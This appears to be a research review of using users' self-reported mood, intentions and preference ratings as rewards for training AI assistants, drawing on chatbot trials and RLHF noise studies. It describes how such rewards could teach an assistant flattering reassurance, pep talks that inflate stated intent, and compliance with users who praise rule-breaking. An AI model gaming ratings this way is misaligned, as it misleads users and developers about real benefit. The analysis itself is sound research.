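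Mood may still affect answers to narrower questions. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* suggests that feelings may mainly influence reports about things that are themselves pleasant or unpleasant, such as whether a job is boring. Answers to "Was your conversation with the assistant helpful?" might well be reports of this kind.

If Yap and colleagues are right, telling a joke just before asking users about their life satisfaction would do little to raise their answers, so the question is harder to game this way than one about momentary mood. But one piece of good advice probably wouldn't change the answers much either, so the developer would need very many users to detect any difference between two replies.

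### What people report after using chatbots

Several studies have used self-reports to test whether talking to a chatbot does people good. None trained a model on the answers, but they indicate how large a signal would be available for such training and how easily a developer could mistake its cause.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these. People who chose to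 use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes in every condition.

The first result is evidence about cause because the researchers assigned the conditions at random. If voice or personal conversation made a difference, it was too small for this trial to detect. The second result is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether having one was better than having none.

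*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial at the UK's AI Security Institute with 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed in one of eight ways. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Participants answered ten questionnaires and rating scales before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% returned. The researchers combined the answers into a single well-being score.

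Three-quarters of the people who discussed a problem reported following the model's advice, but they showed no measurable benefit compared with a control group who talked about hobbies. Straight after the conversation, their well-being score had changed by 0.09 less than the control group's, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.15. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. They also found the advice no more helpful than the control group found theirs. The control group had received plenty of advice while discussing hobbies, and 59.5% reported following it.

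People who reported following the advice had gained 0.11 more in well-being by the follow-up than those who reported ignoring it. But they were already 0.05 ahead at the end of the first session, before they could have followed the advice, so following it cannot explain that early lead. Perhaps these people were more willing to change their lives, or to give a researcher good news. The advantage was at least as large among the hobbyists, which also suggests that it had little to do with solving personal problems. A developer who saw only the follow-up would be tempted to reward the model for whatever it had told the followers.

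The battery included the PHQ-2 and other questionnaires that normally ask about the past two weeks. If the trial kept the usual wording, a 20-minute conversation could hardly change the true answers, so any immediate change in the answers people gave must reflect how they remembered those weeks or how they responded to the questions. The follow-up is a fairer test because two new weeks had passed by then.

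Users whose model had their personal details scored slightly higher at the follow-up (by 0.05) than users whose model had none, but no higher than people who had talked about hobbies. The trial tested one short conversation with one model, and a filter replaced replies flagged as harmful, so its results have little bearing on months of unfiltered use or on people in crisis.

Like the MIT trial, it had no group without a chatbot, but a smaller experiment did. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by contrast, people felt better after every session. The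 two results are compatible if the relief fades between sessions.

Surveys of people who already use AI companions cover longer periods but can establish less about cause. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. It measured well-being with six questions from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. People who gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots scored lower, with a coefficient of −0.48. People whose overall use was more intensive scored higher.

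Participants were surveyed only once, so unhappiness may have come before they used a chatbot for companionship. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. What participants reported about their own use also depended heavily on how they were asked. Only 11.8% chose companionship from a list as their main reason, yet 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" when they described the chatbot in their own words.

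A follow-up survey could in principle settle whether chatbot use or lower well-being came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months, and accounted for each person's well-being at the start. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. There was a small indirect link, with coefficients of only −0.02 to −0.03. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to be doing so a year later, and intensive users at that point reported lower well-being. Less time spent with other people in person appeared to explain most of the connection.

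Intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the 2025 survey and slightly lower well-being in the 2026 one. The later study has the better design, but it lost almost two-thirds of its participants and measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. People whose year had gone badly might have withdrawn from friends and turned to the chatbot. 404 Media mentions another year-long study, of more than 2,000 people, which also linked heavier chatbot use with loneliness, but that link does not show whether the chatbot use caused the loneliness.

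### Asking now or asking next week

If a developer had used the scores from Luettgau and colleagues' trial as a reward, the result would have depended on when the scores were taken. Scores taken straight after the conversation were higher for talk about hobbies than for talk about problems, but two or three weeks later neither kind of talk scored higher. An assistant trained on the immediate scores would learn to change the subject when a user brought up a problem.

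A delay might even reverse the order. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on an experiment that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. The experiment suggested that people can feel better about a conversation with a chatbot and still end up lonelier.

To see what a reversal would do to training, return to the user of the weekly assistant, who is wondering whether to write to her landlord about damp in her bedroom. One possible reply agrees that landlords are impossible and tells her she has earned an evening off. The other warns her that the damp will spread and helps her draft a letter, which she finds unpleasant. Suppose that the developer tries both replies on many users with similar problems and gets these average moods, which are invented:

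| Reply | Mood at the end of the chat | Mood a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 72 | 55 |
| Help with the letter | 58 | 64 |

If the developer bases the reward on ratings given at the end of the chat, reassurance scores 14 points higher than the letter and becomes more common. If the developer waits a week, as Anderson and colleagues would prefer, the letter scores 9 points higher. Both sets of ratings could be honest and accurate, because users felt better after the reassurance and worse a week later.

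A developer who combines the two ratings still has to choose how much each one counts. If the rating at the end of the chat has weight w and the later one has weight 1 − w, reassurance scores 72w + 55(1 − w) and help with the letter scores 58w + 64(1 − w). With equal weights, reassurance scores 63.5 and help with the letter scores 61. Help with the letter scores higher only if the rating a week later gets more than about 61% of the weight.

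## Reports of intent: what people say they want and what they then do

The weekly assistant's last question is "Do you intend to act on the advice you received?" This is the easiest of a user's three answers to check, provided somebody finds out what she did. She either writes to her landlord or doesn't, whereas nobody can observe her mood directly to check a rating of 70.

A user can also report intent through a request ("Write to my landlord about the damp"), a plan ("I'll send it tomorrow") or a reason ("I'm asking because the damp makes me cough"). She may not yet know what she wants the letter to achieve, and she may never send it. A row with the landlord the day before may also have influenced her decision more than the cough did, even if she sincerely believes otherwise.

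### Plans and actions

In *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (2025), Conner and Norman define an intention as a decision or self-instruction to act. Survey questions about chatbots can be looser. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, has participants rate their agreement with "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today." A user could agree because the advice was sensible, without having decided to act on it.

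Across 465 studies that Conner and Norman summarise, people's intentions had an average correlation of 0.42 with what they later did. Some of that correlation comes from habit, since a person who runs every week also intends to run next week. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation was 0.22. Neither figure measures what happens when somebody changes a person's intention, as an assistant would.

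Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that did change intentions. Each one randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, or to a comparison group, and then measured their behaviour. The effect size is

d = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

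The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%. Conner and Norman describe two later reviews. One, of 11 exercise studies, found effects of 0.45 on intention and 0.15 on behaviour. The other, of 25 studies of exercise or healthy eating, found effects of 0.64 on intention and 0.41 on behaviour.

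This gap varies, so the reply that gets the most people to say "I will do this" may not be the one that gets the most people to act, and rewarding what they say could favour the wrong reply. Across the experiments in the 2006 review, the effect on intention correlated at 0.57 with the effect on behaviour, so it accounted for only about a third of the variation. In 15 further experiments, intentions barely moved (0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20. An assistant that puts the finished letter into an addressed e-mail might likewise change behaviour more than intentions, by helping people who already meant to write, but a reward for saying yes would give it almost no credit.

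The opposite error is easy to produce. Suppose that 50 of 100 users say they will write to their landlords and 30 of them do, while 5 of the other 50 write anyway. The assistant then learns to end with a pep talk, which persuades 20 of the doubters to say yes but changes nobody's behaviour. The developer now counts 70 yeses instead of 50, but users still write only 35 letters. If 2 of the 20 persuaded users were already going to write, the share of yeses that lead to a letter has fallen from 60% to 46%, but only a developer who tracks the letters would notice. The published experiments probably understate this risk, because they were not designed to find whatever wording makes people say yes.

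A yes also predicts behaviour better for some people than for others. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable over time and 0.27 among people whose intentions were not. The link is also weaker for difficult goals, and for health behaviour among people in deprived circumstances, who may have less time and money to act on their intentions. A developer who counts every yes equally will overestimate how much the assistant helps users who are less likely to follow through.

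The trial by Luettgau and colleagues gives some reassurance about people's stated intentions to follow a chatbot's advice. Participants rated their intention straight after the conversation, and this rating was the best predictor of whether they reported following the advice at the follow-up. They were also slightly more likely to report following more surprising advice, while ratings of its safety, concreteness and value made no clear difference. However, both the intention and the follow-through were self-reported, so people who like to give encouraging answers would have said yes to both. An exploratory analysis also linked more flattery from the model to more reported following. The researchers did not vary the flattery, so this link may reflect the kind of person who attracts it.

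Experiments on political persuasion have measured people's actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes and urge them to sign a real petition. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and e-mail address. In the first experiment, these participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

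The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Giving people facts about the issue changed their attitudes the most but increased signing the least. With so few combinations, the true correlation could still be around 0.5, and signing a petition takes little effort. The researchers measured support for the petition rather than plans to sign it, so their results are stronger evidence against using agreement as a stand-in for action than against using plans.

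### Questions that change behaviour

Asking people about a plan can affect whether they carry it out, which psychologists call the *question-behaviour effect*. In the original demonstration, from 1980, Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would do something socially desirable. Later, 31% of them reported having done it, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction.

The effect is usually far smaller. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) combined 94 tests with 116,087 participants and found an average effect of 0.14, or 0.07 in the studies with a low risk of bias. If half of the users would have written to their landlords anyway, an effect of 0.07 would add about 3 percentage points. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and Miles, 2016) reports a larger average of 0.24. It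 covers only questions about intentions and predictions, which also had the larger effects in the review by Wilding and colleagues. But two large preregistered trials found no effect on bowel cancer screening or organ donation, so weak or selectively published studies may explain part of the higher figure.

The effect may extend to bad plans too. In *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies*, Wilding, Conner and colleagues report that questions about snacking led people to eat more of both healthy and unhealthy snacks in laboratory experiments with 302 participants at an English university. If our user is thinking about withholding her rent, asking whether she intends to might make her more likely to do it. Laboratory studies tend to find the largest effects, though, so a weekly question in an app may have less influence.

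If the assistant asks every user the same question, any extra letters the question prompts are spread across all its replies and favour none of them. But if the assistant chooses whom to ask, it can get credit for letters the question prompted. A developer can avoid this by choosing at random who gets the question and recording what everyone does afterwards.

Paying people to answer a questionnaire may also cancel its effect on what they do. Wilding and colleagues describe a then-unpublished study in which 97.8% of people who received a questionnaire about bowel screening returned their screening kits. The figure was 94.3% among those also offered £5 to complete the questionnaire, about the same as the 94.5% in a group that received an unrelated one. One explanation is that people who answer without payment persuade themselves that the subject matters to them, and the £5 removes the need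 to do so.

### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people have little or no access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a cause, people pick one that seems plausible, so they are right only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. On this view, users often cannot answer from direct knowledge when a developer asks, "Did the advice change your mind?"

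In some experiments, people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock but not when a snake appeared. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but did not think they were a heartbeat, yet they did not report being any less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in most of the comparable studies. They wrote to the investigators to ask how closely reports and behaviour were correlated. Only three still had the data and could calculate the correlation, which was close to zero in each case.

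People can also change their minds without noticing. Bem and McConnell had participants write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen to do so moved towards the view in the essay, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A developer who wants to know whether a user's trust in people has changed should therefore compare her old and new ratings rather than ask her.

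Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of their supporting studies used unsuitable statistical tests. When the critics reanalysed one of these studies, they found clear evidence that participants did know what had influenced them. They proposed studying when people have such knowledge rather than whether they have it. Ericsson and Simon also defended verbal reports. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes them calling such reports "a rich source of data". Their defence is strongest for thoughts that people voice while working on a problem, and weaker for explanations they give later. By that standard, what a user types while drafting a letter is better evidence than what she writes in a later survey.

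The snake experiment also has a simpler possible explanation, since a rating of fear may be too crude to register a small change. Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right about causes, their argument casts less doubt on reports of purpose. A user who wants the letter to get her damp fixed presumably knows that this is her aim, but she may be guessing about causes, such as whether the assistant's reply persuaded her to write.

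Guesses of this kind can look like detailed evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 and human canvassers asked people for real donations. The people they approached then rated seven ways the conversation might have moved them, such as by stirring emotion or making them anticipate regret, and they rated the AI higher on all seven. The AI may have been better in all seven ways, or people who found the conversation persuasive may have given it high ratings on every item.

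### Requests without a settled aim

Even a direct request can be an unreliable report of intent, because the user may not want anything definite yet. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) names this problem after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and falls asleep while it floods the room. An assistant does something similar when it treats a vague early request as complete and makes decisions the user has not reached. In one of the paper's examples, a person asks how to be more productive when the real trouble is burnout.

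They describe three ways this can go wrong. The assistant may finish the job before the user has worked out what she wants, its first draft may narrow her later thinking, or she may be pleased at the time and regret the result afterwards. For the last case they propose the measure

false satisfaction = max(satisfaction now − satisfaction later, 0)

A user who rates the letter at 80 today and 60 next month gets a score of 20, and one whose rating rises gets 0. Because the score counts falls and ignores rises, random error in the ratings would push the average above 0 even if nobody's satisfaction had changed. The average would be about 4.5 if satisfaction ratings contain as much random error as the mood ratings in the last section (about 8 points each). The proposed measure for the narrowing effect compares the user's final text with the assistant's early drafts, but a close match could also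 mean that the early drafts were good.

Even a user with a clear aim may change her standards when she sees the results. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* (cited in Lee and Kahng, *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, 2026). A user might ask for a firm letter and choose a draft that threatens legal action over a polite one, then reverse that choice a week later after reading several more drafts. A reward model trained on both choices would give the two drafts equal scores, although she preferred one each time. Counting only her later choice would fix this if she had learned what she wanted. But the assistant's drafts may have changed her taste instead, and her recorded choices would be the same either way.

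Lee and Kahng built a tool for people who write a chatbot's instructions, designed to allow for changes in their standards. The user marks a bad output, briefly explains what is wrong with it, labels some similar cases and revises the instructions. The tool keeps every label, so the set of tests for each revision grows. In a study of 16 people, participants wrote more detailed instructions, built larger test sets and were more satisfied when using this tool than when using a simpler one. The study was small and its results may not carry over to people seeking personal advice, but they suggest that showing people examples can help them find out what they want.

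### Asking or inferring

An assistant that doesn't know what a user wants can ask her or work it out from the conversation. Jo and colleagues suggest choosing whichever has the lower expected cost:

expected harm from a wrong reply + λ × cost of asking

The developer sets λ, the weight given to the user's time and patience. Suppose a wrong letter carries a penalty of 10, the assistant guesses right 70% of the time, and asking a question carries a penalty of 2 once λ is included. Guessing then has an expected penalty of 3. Asking has a penalty of 2 if the answer always settles the matter. But if the user hasn't decided what she wants, her answer might remove only half the risk, which raises the expected penalty of asking to 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. With these numbers, asking a simple question is better than guessing when the user knows what she wants. If she is undecided, she may need options to compare.

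Jo and colleagues tried two existing methods on realistic requests for writing, teaching and advice. CollabLLM, which trains a model to consider where a conversation is heading, often produced finished work too early. STaR-GATE, which trains a model to ask clarifying questions, tended to ask generic and sometimes unnecessary ones. The team judged examples instead of counting failures, so the comparison does not show which method is better. Both methods assume that the user has a fixed aim for the model to discover.

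Background information about the user may help a little. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 77.7% of people reported following the advice when the model had their personal details, compared with 73.6% when it did not. But the researchers had asked people for those details, so the result doesn't show that inferring them would help. A fairer test would randomly assign users to an assistant that asks or one that infers, then check weeks later whether they got what they wanted. An assistant could also ask users to confirm its guess, but they may agree to a wrong one, just as many of Hall and colleagues' participants accepted reversed answers.

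Users can also lie about their purpose when the answer depends on it. Jo and colleagues point out that the same maths problem might come from a student who needs to learn the method or an engineer who only needs the solution. If the assistant gives full solutions only to engineers, a student in a hurry has a reason to claim to be one. He then reports that he got what he wanted, and training on that report makes the assistant more likely to accept similar claims. Giving everyone the same reply would remove the reason to lie, but it would serve either the students or the engineers badly.

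## What unreliable answers do to the reward

Users can answer honestly and still contradict themselves from one week to the next. A developer can learn from such answers if the errors are random, because random errors make a preference look weaker than it is without reversing it. But systematic bias can teach the assistant the wrong preference. In most research on this, people rate AI replies or the harmfulness of requests rather than report on themselves.

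### When one answer in five is wrong

The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) took questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two replies to each, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Ten of them came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They stuck with their first choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called it "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%).

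Suppose that a person has a settled preference about every pair, and that each answer independently comes out the wrong way round with probability ε. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

An agreement of 68% implies an ε of 0.2. That would not be unusual, since *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

Now suppose that 90% of users with damp bedrooms truly prefer help with a letter to reassurance. The share of recorded answers that favour the letter is

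0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who choose the better-liked reply. The gap should be 2.20, but the reward model learns 1.05, though it still scores help with the letter higher. With ε at 0.2, the recorded share is always 0.6 times as far from 50% as the true share, so the same reply keeps the majority. However, the developer needs nearly three times as many answers to detect a close preference.

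Noise shrinks the reward gap most when preferences are strong. Even if every user prefers the letter, only 80% of the recorded answers favor it. A reply that 99% of users prefer should have a gap of 4.60, about twice the gap for one that 90% prefer. The noise reduces these gaps to 1.35 and 1.05, so the reward model barely distinguishes a near-unanimous preference from a common one.

If every reward gap shrank by the same proportion, a developer could compensate by loosening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. But people may report their preferences less reliably for some qualities than for others. Suppose 90% of users prefer the more accurate of two replies and 90% prefer the more tactful, but they misreport their preference 5% of the time for accuracy and 30% of the time for tact. The learned gaps are then 1.82 for accuracy and 0.66 for tact, so the assistant will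 sacrifice tact for accuracy, although users care equally about both.

The figure of 0.2 is a rough estimate. Taken separately, the "much better" and "slightly better" answers give values of about 0.15 and 0.29, so a single error rate does not fit even this small sample. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a disagreement even though the participant did not reverse their choice, which makes ε look too high. With 75 judgements, the plausible range for ε is roughly 0.13 to 0.31, or wider because the judgements came from only ten people.

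A retest also can't show whether everybody errs occasionally or some answers are pure guesses. The same problem arose with Converse's voters. If 36% of answers express firm preferences and the other 64% are coin tosses, agreement is again 68%. But a 90% majority among the firm answers then becomes 64% of all answers, and the gap falls to 0.59 instead of 1.05.

Noisy answers also make a reward model look less accurate than it is. The researchers kept only the "much better" judgements for modelling, and their reward model predicted 72.8% of them correctly, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement. But a model can exceed the retest agreement, because two noisy answers match each other less often than one noisy answer matches the truth. If ε is 0.15, a perfect predictor would match 85% of the recorded answers, so the reward model could still improve a good deal.

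Using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a steadier judge in place of erratic people would produce a reward that favours personal detail more than users do. In the same study, GPT-5.2 chose the same reply in 78% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the replies. But over both orders it chose the personalised reply 67% of the time, while users chose it 45% of the time.

### Answers that may not express a preference

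People's own answers can be biased too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether an answer expresses a preference before they decide how to combine it with others. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on people's judgements of its replies.) They borrow from research on non-attitudes and constructed preferences and sort answers into four types:

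| Type | Where the answer comes from | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but the task demands an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task, the scale or the reply | Repair the question or screen the raters |
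| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one | Train on it |

They propose four tests of consistency to tell these apart:

- *Over time:* ask the same person the same question on another day. Very different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- *Across wordings:* ask for the same judgement in different words. A large shift suggests a constructed preference.
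- *Across orders:* swap the order of the replies. A change suggests that the person is settling for the first acceptable option.
- *Across related items:* ask several questions about one underlying value. Answers that do not hang together suggest that the person has no coherent position on it.

They treat ratings within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale as consistent. None of the tests detects when people interpret a question differently from one another, as users might with the phrase "most people", but each person answers it consistently.

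The team applied the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, people from many backgrounds rated chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

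Both figures include differences that may be justified. In 70 of the 136 PRISM cases, the person was rating different replies to the same prompt, and one reply may have been better. The rate also depends on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold and covered 43,933 pairs, the rate was 55%.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs one request really was worse. About 106 of the 240 differences seem to be people who rated the worse request more than 15 points higher, as they should have. (The paper defines this category in two ways, but only the definition in its appendix is compatible with the total of 240.)

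The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave conflicting ratings to the same reply from the same model. One rater scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that had not settled.

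The 57% is a share of the 44 cases, which the researchers had picked for their inconsistency, not of all ratings. They did not classify anybody who gave the same rating twice. They also used the subject of a conversation to help decide the type, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of them was classified as a non-attitude. The paper argues that the problem matters most for value judgements, but its PRISM evidence on those suggests that people had unsettled opinions rather than no opinions.

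The wording test gives better evidence of systematic bias. PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to mean the same thing, yet a person's two ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost equal, at 48 and 49, because people had erred in both directions and the errors cancelled out. For the reactor requests, 24% of people gave ratings that far apart, and the differences did not cancel out, leaving averages of 80 and 65. Some of that 15-point gap may be justified, however, because a single researcher decided that the requests were equivalent, and a reasonable person could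 see a plan that involves "ignoring alarms" as more reckless.

### Erratic raters or discerning ones

The paper's most worrying claim is that inconsistent people judge harm more leniently, so that treating all raters alike biases the reward. To measure inconsistency in PluriHarms, the researchers grouped the requests into themes and computed for each person

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings

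People whose inconsistency was below the median rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than people above it, and the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65.

However, this ratio measures how much a person's ratings vary across different requests, and nobody in this analysis answered the same question twice. On a theme such as privacy, a rater who gives 90 to everything has zero variance, while one who gives 5 to a question about where a chief executive went to university and 90 to a request for a schoolchild's personal details has a large variance, even if she would repeat both ratings exactly a month later. Dividing by her usual spread corrects for how widely she uses the scale, but not for how much she distinguishes between requests within a theme. The lenient raters may be unstable, or they may judge some requests harmless that stricter raters consider dangerous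 because of their subject.

The distinction matters once a developer starts removing raters. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, because developers often have few ratings per item, and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Their appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent half of the raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Since either half alone reverses some verdicts, a comparison with randomly chosen halves would help show how many of these verdicts were so close that almost any filter could have changed them.

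*PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, found that perceptions of harm depend on both the request and the person's perspective. It also found that models that accounted for the individual predicted ratings significantly better than models of the consensus. A filter that removes lenient raters could therefore discard a real point of view as if it were noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether their filter improves a reward model.

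They answer several objections. One is that statisticians already have models for noisy raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, describes a common one, which gives each rater j a "rationality" parameter β. In the Bradley-Terry form this is

P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(βⱼ × (R(A) − R(B)))

A rater with a high β nearly always picks the reply with the higher score, and a rater with a β of 0 picks at random. According to the review, the model cannot describe someone who is careful about medical advice and arbitrary about greetings, because it gives each person a single β for all contexts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models could fit such patterns, but reply that the four types of answer need different treatment. If people misunderstand a question, for example, a developer should rewrite it, because adjusting β will not fix the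 wording. They also say that the errors lean towards leniency, but this claim rests on the ratio that also penalises discerning raters.

Another objection is that people weren't paying attention. The researchers respond that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and perform well on unambiguous items, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of them, though people who pass a check can still lapse later. The rater who gave a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no preference, or may have been clicking through. The ratings are equally useless for the reward in both cases, but better instructions might help if the rater was careless and would not help if the rater had no preference.

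### Praise for the wrong replies

Feedback may seem more trustworthy when users volunteer it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such feedback in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare chatbots. In 109 conversations, they labelled every user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of complaint or request for repair, or no feedback. When two of them labelled the same conversations, their agreement on whether a message contained feedback was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

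Finding feedback automatically was harder. When the team gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and asked it to label each message, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A developer who trains on such labels adds the detector's errors to the errors in the users' own feedback. Estimates of how much feedback exists also vary with the method. *WildReward* (2026) classed about 82% of a sample of follow-up messages in WildChat as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive, whereas Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of the messages late in a conversation.

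Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones in both collections. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising a model for going along with inappropriate requests, and in LMSYS many were encouraging it to break its safety rules. *WildReward* describes users complaining when a model correctly refuses a sensitive question. A reward built from praise and complaints would favour the harmful reply in both situations.

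This bias may be modest overall. Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies that Liu and colleagues sampled, and they were about equally common whether users praised, complained or did neither. Most complaints therefore had another cause. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were better on average than the others, which suggests that many users were thanking the model for good work.

To see whether the feedback was worth training on, the team tried several methods on two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. One method made praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. With it, Vicuna scored about the same as before on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions, and worse on WildBench, a harder test built from real requests. Another method had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised replies using the user's complaints, then trained the small model on the rewrites. For comparison, the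 team trained models on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts, which used no feedback.

Using the complaints gave higher MT-Bench scores than using random prompts in three of four comparisons, with Vicuna scoring 6.86 instead of 6.19 in the best case. On WildBench, it gave lower scores in all four. Mistral, trained on WildChat, scored 31.8 with the complaints and 56.2 without them. The researchers suggest that a model that learns to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Jin and colleagues had more success with rewrites of this kind, but most of their gain appeared only after they filtered the messages for quality. In both studies, other language models graded the benchmark answers, so we can't tell from either set of scores whether the users who complained would have been happier.

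### Giving reliable raters more weight

A developer can give some raters' answers more weight instead of removing raters. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every comparison has a hidden true answer (A, B or a tie) and estimate how often each rater reports it. The procedure estimates the true answers from the votes, scores each rater by how well their votes match those estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

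One good rater can then outvote two poor ones. Ignoring ties, suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of these votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if A is correct and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if B is correct. B is therefore four times as likely as A, although a simple majority would pick A.

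The method drops comparisons it classifies as ties and weights the rest by how much the reliable raters agree. The weights vary only moderately. At the paper's standard setting, they range from 0.50 for an evenly split comparison to 0.88 for a unanimous one. A three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters gets a weight of about 0.51.

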